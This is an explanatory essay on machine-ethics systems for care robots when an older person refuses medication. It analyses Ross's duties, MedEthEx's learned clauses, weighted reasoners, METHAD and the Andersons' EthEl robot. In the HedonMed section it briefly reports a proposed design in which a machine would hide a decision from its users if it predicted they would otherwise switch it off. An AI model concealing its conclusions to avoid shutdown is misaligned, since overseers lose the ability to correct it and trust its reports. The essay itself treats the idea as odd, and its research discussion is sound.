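# Machine ethics systems for care robots when an older person refuses help

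## The problem: a robot, a refusal and two duties in conflict

Machine ethics studies how machines ought to behave toward people and how to build that behavior into them. It differs from computer ethics, which mostly concerns what people do with machines. Since the mid-2000s, a small group of researchers in the field has worked on robots that care for older people, particularly on cases where the robot offers something meant to protect a person and the person refuses it.

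Picture an assisted-living home at ten in the morning. A robot finds a resident in the dayroom, brings her a tablet and a glass of water, and reminds her that the dose is due. She says no. Perhaps the tablet upsets her stomach, or she believes she took it at breakfast. She may simply have had enough of tablets. The robot could respond in at least six ways:

- accept the refusal and leave;
- record it, so that staff can read about it later;
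- remind her again, now or in half an hour;
- try to persuade her, by giving reasons or asking for hers;
- notify a human such as a nurse or doctor;
- proceed physically, for instance by putting the tablet in her mouth.

The robot can easily combine some of these options, such as accepting a refusal and recording it. Overriding a refusal means going ahead with care anyway or acting against the person's stated wish. The last option is the clearest example, but notifying someone is also an override if the person has asked the robot to tell nobody.

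Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built the best-known early systems for this situation and gave them only a few of these options. *Robot Be Good*, their article in Scientific American, describes a robot that can remind the person again, accept the refusal, or e-mail the "overseer", their word for the responsible human. An earlier program of theirs chooses between accepting a patient's refusal and trying once more to change the patient's mind. Neither system has the option of using physical force. Force is a more realistic possibility with robots that help a person dress or that move to prevent an accident.

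### Duties that can give way

The choice is hard because the robot's designers want it to let the resident decide about her own body and care, but also to protect her health. Most early work on the problem treats these as prima facie duties, which means that each is binding unless a stronger duty in the same situation outweighs it.

The term comes from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, who rejected two simpler accounts of duty in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Immanuel Kant held that duties such as keeping a promise allow no exceptions, and G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross thought neither account matched what people believe when they reflect. In his example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if doing so would let them help the victims of a serious accident. Ross's reason is that both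 duties apply and relieving distress is "more of a duty" in those circumstances, a judgment that doesn't require adding up the total good.

Ross listed seven such duties: keeping promises, making up for one's past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing others good), self-improvement, and nonmaleficence (not injuring others). He did not claim that the list was complete. A marginal gain does not settle a conflict between these duties. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, Ross held that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it. Likewise, if the resident has a real claim to decide about her own care, a robot cannot justify overriding it by calculating that the tablet would leave her very slightly better off.

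Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, explains that on this view an outweighed duty still counts, arguably with all its original force. So it may be right to call the nurse against the resident's wishes, but the intrusion still counts against doing so, which is a reason to pick the least intrusive response that would keep her safe.

Ross's seven duties do not include a duty to respect other people's choices. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made such respect one of the four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook first published in 1979 that has shaped medical ethics ever since. The principles are respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence, and justice, which here means a fair distribution of health care and its burdens. The tablet case involves the first three.

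In their chapter *Respect for Autonomy*, Beauchamp and Childress give autonomy "only prima facie standing", meaning that other moral considerations can override it. They say others may restrict choices that endanger public health, could harm innocent people, or need a scarce resource nobody has the funds for. A resident's choice to skip her own tablet fits none of these examples. Acting against her wishes for her own good would be paternalism, which needs a separate justification.

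They also hold that respect for autonomy includes positive obligations. Health professionals must disclose information, check that the patient understands it, and help her decide well. A first reminder that briefly explains what the tablet is for can therefore serve the resident's autonomy, especially if she thinks she has already taken it. But the Andersons count reminding too often, or notifying the overseer too soon, as a violation of the same duty.

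Care-robot researchers have broadened Ross's duty of nonmaleficence. Ross defined it as a duty not to injure others and thought it more stringent than the duty to do good. A robot that lets a resident go without her tablet has not injured her in that sense. The Andersons, however, extend nonmaleficence to include preventing harm, so a robot that stands by while she misses an important dose violates it. The extension makes sense for a machine whose whole job is to look after people. But it reclassifies much of what Ross would have called beneficence as nonmaleficence. If the system also gives this part the greater weight of nonmaleficence, it will lean toward intervening before anyone has looked at a particular case.

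### No procedure for the conflict

Ross described the right act as the one, among those open to the agent, with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. He wrote that "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down" for striking that balance. He compared judging what to do in a particular case to judging the beauty of a poem, which nobody deduces from a list of its merits and faults. He thought this judgment was highly fallible but the only guide available.

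Many philosophers found this unsatisfying. John Rawls complained that a theory with several principles and no account of how to weigh them is "but half a conception". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* entry includes this remark alongside similar complaints from Ross's time.

The four principles of biomedical ethics leave the same gap. According to Furlan, Beauchamp and Childress at first balanced the principles case by case, but later made them more specific and used balancing for the conflicts that remained. A more specific rule for the dayroom might be "accept a refusal unless the missed dose endangers life". This rule would need exceptions, since the resident may already be dying or may find the side effects worse than the risk. Furlan argues that no finite list could capture all such exceptions.

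Other writers rank the principles instead, and require the highest to be fully satisfied before the next one counts. Furlan cites Tristram Engelhardt, who puts autonomy above beneficence, and Bernard Gert and colleagues, who put nonmaleficence above their other principles. Either ranking would be easy to program. A robot that always put autonomy first would accept a competent resident's refusal of a drug that keeps her alive, if protecting her counts as beneficence. If it always put nonmaleficence first, and that principle were extended to cover preventing harm, it would contest every refusal that carried any risk.

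*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that weighing one principle against another always involves an appeal to what is good and bad for human beings, and that the four principles don't include a theory of this. Someone therefore has to decide how much an undisturbed morning is worth compared with slightly better blood pressure.

When duties conflict, a nurse can use judgment instead of a fixed rule and answer for the decision afterwards. A program needs a rule for choosing an action in such cases, called a decision principle, and its designers must supply it. The central difficulty in building these systems is establishing where that rule comes from and why anyone should trust it.

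### When a "no" is an autonomous decision

Respect for autonomy protects autonomous choices, and a spoken "no" is only evidence of such a choice. For Beauchamp and Childress, people act autonomously when they act intentionally, with understanding, and free of influences that control what they do. To refuse the tablet autonomously, the resident should understand her condition and what is likely to happen without the drug. She should also be free of outside pressure, whether from a relative or from lack of money, and of inner constraints that prevent her from deciding for herself, such as pain, the effects of another drug, or a passing fear.

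In Beauchamp and Childress's account, a choice is either intentional or not, while understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. They require only a substantial degree of each, since people make hardly any real decisions with full understanding, and the threshold varies with the kind of decision. Autonomy also depends on the particular choice rather than the person's general condition. A capable person may fail to choose autonomously on a given day because of illness or depression, and a person declared legally incompetent may still make an autonomous choice, such as refusing medication.

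Dementia makes these conditions hard to judge because cognition fluctuates, as Paul (2024) points out in *Dementia Research*. A person's capacity for a given decision can also shift with the time of day, medication and comfort, according to *Healthcare Decision Making*, a guide from HIGN, a geriatric nursing institute. Many people with dementia also keep some of the relevant abilities and lose others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* entry treats wrongly judging a person capable or incapable as a moral failure, since the first leaves her unprotected and the second takes away a decision that was hers to make.

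The Andersons' medication scenario avoids this difficulty by assuming that the patient is a competent adult. This is a fair starting point and lets the researchers study the conflict of duties on its own. However, a human must have established that the patient has capacity before the robot arrives, and the results do not directly apply to a resident whose capacity is in doubt.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

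A machine can behave well around a refusal without containing any ethics that a reader of its code would recognize. The philosopher James Moor drew the distinction that the field still uses. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, separates four kinds of agent:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad effects on people. Moor's example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
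- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, like a cockpit alarm that sounds when the plane nears the ground.
- An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about varied situations and, where principles conflict, works out a resolution that fits the facts.
- A full ethical agent can do this too and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

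A pill dispenser that locks after one dose to prevent an overdose is an implicit ethical agent. It registers a refusal only as an unopened drawer. A robot that weighs the resident's "no" against the harm of a missed dose is at least an attempt at an explicit ethical agent. Moor allows that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree, and a program with a single principle and three options is a borderline case.

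The Andersons aim for explicit ethical robots for two reasons. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and a general principle may cover cases that nobody programmed in. The robot can also cite the principle when someone asks why it called the nurse. Moor considered such robots futuristic in 2007. The Andersons later wrote that, to their knowledge, their medication robot was the first to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

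Moor also proposed testing such machines by comparing their decisions with human judgments about what a robot should do, and by assessing the justifications the machines give. But Moor separated competence from whether the machine should be deciding at all. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, and she would probably still wish, with justification, to choose for herself. An older person could likewise object to a medication robot deciding for them, even if it agreed with the experts on every test case.

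### Three ways to build the reasoner

The most direct method is to write the rules in advance, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and the Second requires obedience only where it does not conflict with the First. A robot following these laws would therefore override a resident's refusal of the tablet whenever missing the dose could hurt her. Moor argues that human plans nearly always carry some risk, so a robot that took the First Law literally might interfere with many of them. Working systems use narrower rules, sometimes in an ethical governor, a separate module that checks a robot's possible actions against rules and blocks, permits or triggers them.

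Designers can also have the machine learn its rules from cases. They describe situations in which people have already judged what was right, and an algorithm looks for a principle that fits those judgments. The Andersons used this method, including for EthEl, their design for an elder-care robot. The result depends on whose judgments are used. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed in 2005 to mine the web for what most people consider acceptable. The Andersons prefer cases on which ethicists agree, and say machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. That condition would prevent a robot from deciding on its own what to do in many cases where an older person refuses help.

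The remaining approach is to predict what each action would lead to and choose the best result. Some robots carry a consequence engine for this, a simulator that predicts the outcome of each possible action before the robot acts. Prediction alone does not rank the outcomes, so the designer has to add a measure of value. The simplest comes from hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure:

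total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over everyone affected

As an invented example, suppose intensity runs from −2 to 2, duration is measured in days, and a further reminder halves the risk of pain. If the robot accepts the refusal, the resident gets half a day of mild relief (intensity 1 × 0.5 days × probability 1 = 0.5) but risks three days of severe pain (−2 × 3 = −6, times the probability). If it reminds her again, she is irritated for half a day (−0.5) but her risk is halved. With a 10 percent chance of pain, accepting scores −0.1 and reminding −0.8, so the robot accepts. Once the chance passes one in three, reminding scores higher. The calculation counts her refusal only through the relief or irritation she feels, with no separate term for her right to decide.

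Designers can combine the methods, and different methods can produce similar results. In the collection *Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015), Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas compared a version of act utilitarianism with the Andersons' duties and reached the same verdict in the medical case that the Andersons had studied. They took this as evidence against the need for prima facie duties. It also shows that we can learn little about a method from one shared verdict. A better test would be a case in which a resident understands her situation, refuses the tablet, and would hardly mind if the robot ignored her refusal.

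## MedEthEx: learning from four cases when to accept a refusal

MedEthEx is a computer program that advises health workers whose patients have turned down treatment. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe the one dilemma it handles, in which a competent adult has rejected a recommended treatment and the health worker must decide whether to accept the decision as final or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker answers questions about the case, an interface turns the answers into scores, and the program names the better action. The team began with an adviser partly because a human user can supply the facts and because they expected the public to accept advice more readily than a machine that acts on its own.

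### Turning a refusal into numbers

Each of the two actions gets a score on three duties:

- Nonmaleficence runs from −2 (the action will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented) to +2 (it will probably prevent severe harm).
- Beneficence runs from −2 (the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly) to +2 (this action probably will).
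- Respect for autonomy takes only three values. Trying again scores −1. Accepting scores +1 if the worker believes the refusal is not fully autonomous, and +2 if the worker believes it is.

The harm at stake and the lost benefit can each be none, some or severe, and the refusal either is or isn't fully autonomous, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. For the correct answers, the team relied on Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's book *Deciding for Others* (1989) and on the project's own ethicist, whose views they say reflect a general consensus.

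They trained the program on four of the 18:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a life-threatening infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept.
- A patient refuses a drug that could only ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because of untrue rumors that it is unsafe. The worker should accept, since so little is at stake.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The worker should try again.
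- A patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face. It has damaged his career and social life, and his doctor thinks he refuses out of depression. The worker should try again.

The table lists the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column shows the duty differentials, which are the correct action's scores minus the other action's.

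| Case | Try again | Accept | Correct action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| Rumors | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| Facial surgery | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

The same few months count twice in the chemotherapy case, as a harm (dying sooner) and as a lost benefit (a longer life). The scale has no rule for when one fact should count under two duties.

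### How the program learns its clauses

The team used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit if-then rules from examples. The program learns when one action "supersedes", or is ethically preferable to, another. Each rule, or clause, sets a minimum for each of the three differentials, and an action supersedes the other if it satisfies any one clause.

The four training cases are the positive examples. Swapping the two actions in each case reverses the signs and gives four negative examples, in which the wrong action comes first: (4, 4, −3), (0, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 2) and (0, −4, 2). The algorithm starts from the most general rule, that any action supersedes any other. This rule covers every positive example, but also every negative one. The algorithm therefore raises the minimums until the clause covers no negative examples but still covers at least one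 positive example. It then adds clauses to cover the remaining positive examples.

For the antibiotic case, a single limit is enough. None of the negative examples has an autonomy differential above 2, so a minimum of 3 excludes them all and the other two duties can take any value. The rumors case needs a limit on all three duties, because different negative examples come close to it in different directions. Writing ΔN, ΔB and ΔA for the differentials on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the four learned clauses are:

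1. Autonomy clause: ΔN ≥ −4, ΔB ≥ −4, ΔA ≥ 3
2. Low-stakes clause: ΔN ≥ −1, ΔB ≥ −3, ΔA ≥ −1
3. Harm clause: ΔN ≥ 1, ΔB ≥ −4, ΔA ≥ −2
4. Benefit clause: ΔN ≥ −4, ΔB ≥ 3, ΔA ≥ −2

A minimum of −4 has no effect because no differential can be lower. Every other minimum is exactly one point above the value in some negative example, which is the lowest the examples allow. Anderson and colleagues take the result to mean that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

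The clauses give the expected answer in all 14 cases that the program did not train on. The autonomy clause covers eight of them, the low-stakes clause one and the harm clause five. The benefit clause is needed only for the surgery case that produced it.

This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the four training cases were well chosen and already settle 12 of the 14 answers. In each of those 12 cases, the correct action does at least as well on every duty as the correct action in one of the training cases. For example, if a worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will lead to death, the worker should also accept one that risks a rash. Only the other two cases require real generalization. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient faces some harm or severe harm, but no loss of benefit. The program recommends trying again, and the ethicists agree.

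### One point on the autonomy score

Suppose a patient refuses a life-saving treatment because of a false belief about it. Trying again scores (2, 2, −1) and accepting scores (−2, −2, 1), which gives differentials of (4, 4, −2) for trying again. These satisfy the harm clause, so the program recommends trying again.

If the worker instead judges the same refusal to be fully autonomous, the autonomy score for accepting it rises from +1 to +2, and the differentials for trying again become (4, 4, −3). No clause allows an autonomy differential below −2. The differentials for accepting are (−4, −4, 3), which satisfy the autonomy clause, so the program recommends letting the patient die.

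The worker's judgment of whether a refusal is fully autonomous can reverse the program's answer. That judgment alone decides nine of the 18 cases, because the program accepts every refusal that the worker calls fully autonomous. Autonomy comes in degrees, but the worker can give only two answers and cannot record being unsure.

Even the training cases are open to dispute on this point. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, ask whether the religious patient in the antibiotic case might be under pressure from a religious leader. If so, his refusal would not be fully autonomous, and the correct answer would be to try again. The scores do not reflect that he could die if the system wrongly accepts his refusal, whereas wrongly trying again would only mean another conversation.

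### Why the team rejected weights

A simpler design would multiply each differential by a fixed weight for its duty and add up the results. Anderson and colleagues decided that linear weights could not capture how the duties relate. Two of their training cases are enough to prove this for the scale they used. Let N, B and A be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy.

- In the antibiotic case accepting must win, so 3A > 4(N + B).
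- In the chemotherapy case trying again must win, so 2(N + B) > 2A, which means N + B > A.

Together these give 3A > 4(N + B) > 4A, which is impossible for any positive A.

The scale causes the problem as much as the adding does. A fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than a partly autonomous one, and that point has to outweigh a death. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, weights of 1.05 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases. The learned clauses instead solve the problem by letting an autonomy differential of 3 override any opposing considerations.

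### Outside the 18 cases

The differential for each of the three duties can range from −4 to 4, which makes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations. The clauses produce an answer for every combination, but many of the answers make no sense.

The low-stakes clause is the main problem. Differentials of (−1, −1, −1) satisfy it, so the program prefers an action that is slightly worse on every duty. The clause even accepts (−1, −3, −1). Two actions with identical scores have differentials of (0, 0, 0), so each supersedes the other. This kind of contradiction occurs at 151 of the 729 combinations, or about one in five.

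None of these combinations can occur in the original dilemma, where harm and benefit never count against trying again and the autonomy differential is always 2 or 3 points in favor of accepting. But they can easily occur in ordinary care. For example, a resident who only partly understands her situation might refuse a strong painkiller that would greatly improve her days but would probably cause a severe fall. If the worker tries again and succeeds, the resident gets both the benefit and the harm, so trying again has differentials of (−4, 4, −2) and satisfies the benefit clause. Accepting has differentials of (4, −4, 2) and satisfies the harm clause. A program that stopped at the first action to pass would therefore recommend whichever one it checked first.

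Anderson and colleagues do call the low-stakes clause "somewhat speculative". They assume that an action in an untested region is preferable until they find a counterexample, when they would tighten the clause. They see this as an application of reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. That is reasonable for questions only an ethicist can answer. However, no ethicist is needed to establish that two actions cannot each be better than the other, and the designers could have built that requirement into the learning. Their consistency check tests only whether a clause covers a known negative example. The missing requirement became more important when the Andersons reused the principle in EthEl, a robot whose scores change over time.

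### Setting the weights by hand

Pontier and Hoorn assigned weights to the duties, an approach the Andersons had rejected. They gave autonomy a weight of 1, nonmaleficence 0.74 and beneficence 0.52, choosing these values by hand to match the order of importance they saw in the Andersons' principle. They scored each action between −1 and 1 on each duty, and their system selects the action with the higher weighted total.

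Pontier and Hoorn tested the reasoner on six cases from Buchanan and Brock, including the four that trained MedEthEx. At first it got the antibiotic case wrong, as the algebra above predicts. Trying again to persuade the patient scored 0.76 and accepting the refusal scored about −0.3, so the reasoner would have challenged a fully autonomous refusal. They fixed this by adding a rule that raises the total of any action with the maximum autonomy score by 2. With that rule, the reasoner matched the ethicists in all six cases.

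The match doesn't tell us much, because the order of the weights came from a principle that the Andersons had learned from the same source. The reasoner also gives a different answer from MedEthEx in a case that Pontier and Hoorn did not test. Suppose a refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient faces some harm but no loss of benefit. The harm contributes 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37 in favor of trying again, which is less than the 0.5 that autonomy contributes against it. The reasoner therefore accepts the refusal, while MedEthEx would try again. If the worker also records the harm as a lost benefit, as the ethicists did with the cancer patient's months, that adds 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26 and the reasoner tries again. The answer from a weighted total can therefore depend on whether the worker records the same loss once or twice.

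Pontier and Hoorn suspect that most laypeople might question a refusal of life-saving medicine, whatever the ethicists think. They also note that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would receive the same scores as the religious refusal, although many countries forbid active euthanasia. They suggest that a companion robot might give moral reasoning somewhat less weight than a medical adviser should, since people can find a morally perfect character boring.

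### A single duty to produce enough welfare

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, argue that a machine should eventually have only one duty instead of a list. That duty is to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means choosing an option that is good enough, whether or not it is the best. They count an option as good enough if it brings an overall gain in happiness for some people and makes nobody unhappy. This test is hard to apply to a refusal because trying again usually annoys the patient and accepting the refusal may harm the patient's health.

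The Andersons and Armen had already tried hedonistic act utilitarianism in a program called JEREMY. They moved on because most ethicists think the theory can permit violating individual rights when the total benefit is large enough. Lucas and Comstock reply that this objection begs the question, because it assumes that the exceptions people intuitively make are justified. They accept that a machine should start with something like Ross's duties, but only as rules of thumb for when it lacks the time or information to calculate.

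*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* imagines an agent of this kind, HedonMed, which would initially give much the same results as the Andersons' robot. The claim that the two theories reach the same verdict in the Andersons' case rests on this. Nobody has built HedonMed, and its inventors say it needs technology that did not exist when they wrote. They also explain the Andersons' robot by adding up its scores on the three duties, which the Andersons do not do. In the antibiotic case, addition gives 3 for trying again and −2 for accepting, so it favors trying again, but the Andersons trained their program to accept the refusal.

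The theories disagree about the refusals that matter most. HedonMed would treat control over one's own life as an important part of welfare, but would override even a fully autonomous decision on the rare occasions when welfare required it. It would also weigh other people's interests equally with the patient's, so it could leave one patient in tolerable pain if another needed the same medicine to survive. It is unclear whether it would accept the religious refusal, because Lucas and Comstock set aside the question of how far a machine's decisions must agree with a patient's religious views. They add an odd safeguard, which is that if HedonMed predicted that its users would find a decision so inhumane that they would switch it off, it would have a decisive reason not to reveal that decision.

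### METHAD: learning the weights from clinical cases

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) built a much broader adviser called METHAD, described in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. They point out that the law already protects an informed refusal by a patient with full capacity, so MedEthEx's dilemma is among the less controversial ones in a hospital. METHAD also takes cases about children, advance directives, futile treatment and the withdrawal of life support. It outputs a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favor).

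METHAD runs on a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which each node stands for something a person can name. The map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes hold facts about the case, such as the patient's age or the treatment's likely effect on life expectancy. Others stand for autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence. At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that feed into it, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. This repeats until the values settle. Users can rate a patient's decisional capacity at four levels, from "not capable" to "fully capable", a finer scale than MedEthEx had.

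The team used a genetic algorithm to set the strength of the connections. It starts with random sets of strengths, keeps those whose outputs come closest to the known answers, combines them, and occasionally changes them at random. The known answers came from 69 cases in published collections. Where a collection gave no preferred solution, the team's ethicists supplied the decision they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach.

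METHAD also made errors on the kind of case that simple weights get wrong. When a fully competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, its output in favor of treating the patient was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Many of the training cases combined a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, and the algorithm had trouble learning that a patient's decision can override these factors. Meier and colleagues reduced the problem by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor. The added examples make METHAD more likely to accept a refusal, whereas the extra rule that Pontier and Hoorn used guarantees this result for every refusal with the top autonomy score.

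To test METHAD, the team repeatedly trained it on two thirds of the cases and tried it on the rest. It agreed with the textbooks and ethicists in 92 percent of the training cases and 75 percent of the test cases. Results varied widely by type of case:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
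| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

The figure for refusals is encouraging, but each test set included only three or four refusals. The three mental health cases are too few to support any conclusion, and a care home would need far more evidence from such cases, since depression and confusion often make it unclear whether a refusal is autonomous. Meier and colleagues say that METHAD needs hundreds more cases and do not intend it for unsupervised use in the foreseeable future.

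### What experts' verdicts can teach a machine

MedEthEx and METHAD both learn from expert verdicts, and critics doubt that a machine can learn very much this way. *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) compares METHAD with programs that detect lung cancer. Those programs can outperform radiologists because later tests show which early scans contained cancer, including some the radiologists missed. No later test reveals the right answer to an ethical case, so a program that trains only on the verdicts of ethics committees can at best match the committees. The training cases were also rather obvious, so it is uncertain whether the same trade-offs apply to hard cases, such as whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life.

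Demaree-Cotton and colleagues do see a use for METHAD as an aid. It displays the weight it has given to each principle, so a committee that disagrees with it can work out where and explain its reasons to the patient. The clauses in MedEthEx are at least as easy to inspect, so a reader can find their contradictions with pencil and paper.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object to any reliance on ethicists' intuitions. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details sway people's moral intuitions, and argue that professional ethicists do no better. Their evidence on ethicists is indirect, since the review they cite looked at whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs.

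They also object to treating autonomy as a number. They argue that if sending one innocent manager to prison would benefit 10,000 shareholders, the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent her imprisonment. This would be true of a system that added up its scores. The clauses in MedEthEx would block the plan without such a score, because none of them allows an autonomy differential below −2, however large the benefit.

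Hooker and Kim make a better point about autonomy. In their view, a person acts on a plan with conditions attached, and others violate her autonomy when they interfere with that plan. If she plans to cross the road once no cars are coming, pulling her out of the way of a car she cannot see does not interfere with her plan. A resident who refuses a tablet because she thinks she took it at breakfast has decided not to take it twice, and showing her that the breakfast dose is still in the box does not go against that decision. MedEthEx scores a second attempt at −1 for autonomy whether the worker is correcting a mistake or merely nagging. In the rumors case, this leads it to recommend leaving a patient with a false belief that the worker might have corrected in a sentence.

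## EthEl and its successors: when to remind and when to report

Unlike MedEthEx, which advises a health worker who then decides what to do, the Andersons' next system acts on its own conclusions. EthEl, short for "ethical elder care robot", reminds a person to take medication and, if the person refuses, either accepts the refusal or notifies the overseer. Anderson and Anderson presented it in *ETHEL* (2008), a paper for a symposium on AI in eldercare.

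The Andersons reused the MedEthEx principle for EthEl rather than training the system on new cases, reasoning that the robot faces the same dilemma in another setting. Notifying the overseer corresponds to trying again to change the patient's mind, and not notifying corresponds to accepting the refusal. The same three duties apply, and the robot also uses the principle to decide when a reminder is justified.

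The match is not exact. A doctor who tries again talks only to the patient, but a robot that notifies someone tells another person about the refusal, and that person may have power over the resident's daily life. However, a nurse who gets the message may listen to the resident's reasons and do nothing more. Notifying can therefore intrude more or less than a second conversation, depending on who the overseer is and what they do next.

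EthEl never forces a dose. The strongest thing it can do is tell a human.

### From the doctor's entries to a message

The overseer, typically a doctor, enters five facts about each drug, which the Andersons list in Scientific American:

- the time of the dose;
- the maximum harm that could result from missing it;
- how long that harm would take to occur;
- the maximum good the drug could do;
- how long it would take for that benefit to disappear.

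The program uses these entries to work out how the scores change over time. As the hours pass, reminding scores higher on preventing harm and doing good, and not reminding scores lower. Once the person has disregarded a reminder, the scores for notifying and not notifying change in the same way. The robot acts when the duty differentials satisfy one of the clauses.

The article does not give the formula, so the two timelines below are illustrations based on assumptions. The harm and benefit scores start at 0 when the dose is due and rise in a straight line to a maximum of 1 for "some" or 2 for "considerable". Not acting gets the same score with a minus sign. As in MedEthEx, acting scores −1 on autonomy and not acting scores +1. The dose is due at 10:00, the resident turns down the first reminder, and the robot reminds her once more before it notifies anyone.

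Under these assumptions, the robot acts when the harm differential reaches 1 or the benefit differential reaches 3. The painkiller in the table has a considerable benefit that disappears over four hours, and missing a dose does no harm. Missing the vital drug causes considerable harm after eight hours. For simplicity, the example assumes the doctor has entered no separate benefit for this drug.

| Time | Painkiller: benefit differential | Vital drug: harm differential |
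|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 | 0 |
| 11:00 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12:00 | 2 | 1 (remind, then notify if she refuses) |
| 13:00 | 3 (remind, then notify if she refuses) | |

In general, if the harm is considerable, the robot acts when a quarter of the time to maximum harm has passed. If there is only some harm, it acts at the halfway point. For a considerable benefit, it waits until three quarters of the time has passed. If the drug offers only some benefit, the differential never rises above 2, and the resident can keep refusing without the robot reporting it.

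That ordering is sensible, but it depends heavily on how the doctor describes the drug. If the doctor regards untreated pain as a considerable harm instead of a lost benefit, the harm differential for the painkiller reaches 1 at 11:00, two hours earlier, although nothing about the drug or the resident has changed.

The timing also depends on the minimum of 1 in the harm clause, which no ethicist chose. The algorithm arrived at 1 because it raises its minimums one point at a time. MedEthEx used whole-number scores, so in its dilemma the harm differential for trying again was always 0, 2 or 4. A minimum of either 1 or 2 would therefore separate some harm from none and give the same answers in all 18 cases. The choice matters when harm builds up gradually. With a minimum of 2, the robot would not act on the vital drug until 14:00. Rounding every score toward zero would cause the same delay,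 and it would also hold back the message about the painkiller until 14:00, when the benefit is completely gone.

### No question about the refusal itself

None of the five entries concerns the resident's reasons. EthEl treats her as competent and does not check whether a particular refusal is autonomous. It therefore responds the same way to a resident who thinks she took the tablet at breakfast, one who feels sick, and one who has spent weeks thinking about stopping the drug.

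Under the clauses it inherited, EthEl would never challenge a fully autonomous refusal. If it scored refusals as fully autonomous, it would never notify anyone, even while a resident was dying. A robot that uses these clauses and sometimes notifies someone must therefore be scoring refusals as less than fully autonomous.

The assumption that no refusal the robot meets will be fully autonomous is consistent with the Andersons' assumption of competence, since competent people do not always choose autonomously. But it is a large assumption, and their popular account obscures it. Under the MedEthEx principle, health workers were to challenge only refusals that were not fully autonomous. The robot's version in Scientific American omits that condition, so the robot should challenge any decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

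A robot that cannot tell a considered refusal from a confused one might do best to report both to someone who can. The nurse would then have to find out why the resident refused, and a message that reports only a missed dose gives little help with that.

### The Nao demonstration

By 2010 the Andersons had put the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. The robot can find a patient, walk over with the medication, talk to the patient and e-mail the overseer if necessary. The learning takes place while the designers are writing the software, and the robot then applies a fixed principle. This makes its behavior easier to predict, but the robot does not revise its principle if a nurse replies that a resident's refusal is reasonable.

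Anderson and Anderson describe the Nao version as a prototype in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. The prototype shows that a robot can use an explicit ethical principle to choose its actions, but not how residents would react to weeks of reminders.

The same paper describes a hypothetical later robot on its rounds in an assisted-living home. It tells a resident that it is time to take a drug that will make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later, so the robot accepts the delay. When the robot returns, the doctor's information indicates that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the drug. He ignores the second reminder. The robot explains why it cannot accept another delay, gets no answer, and goes to find a nurse.

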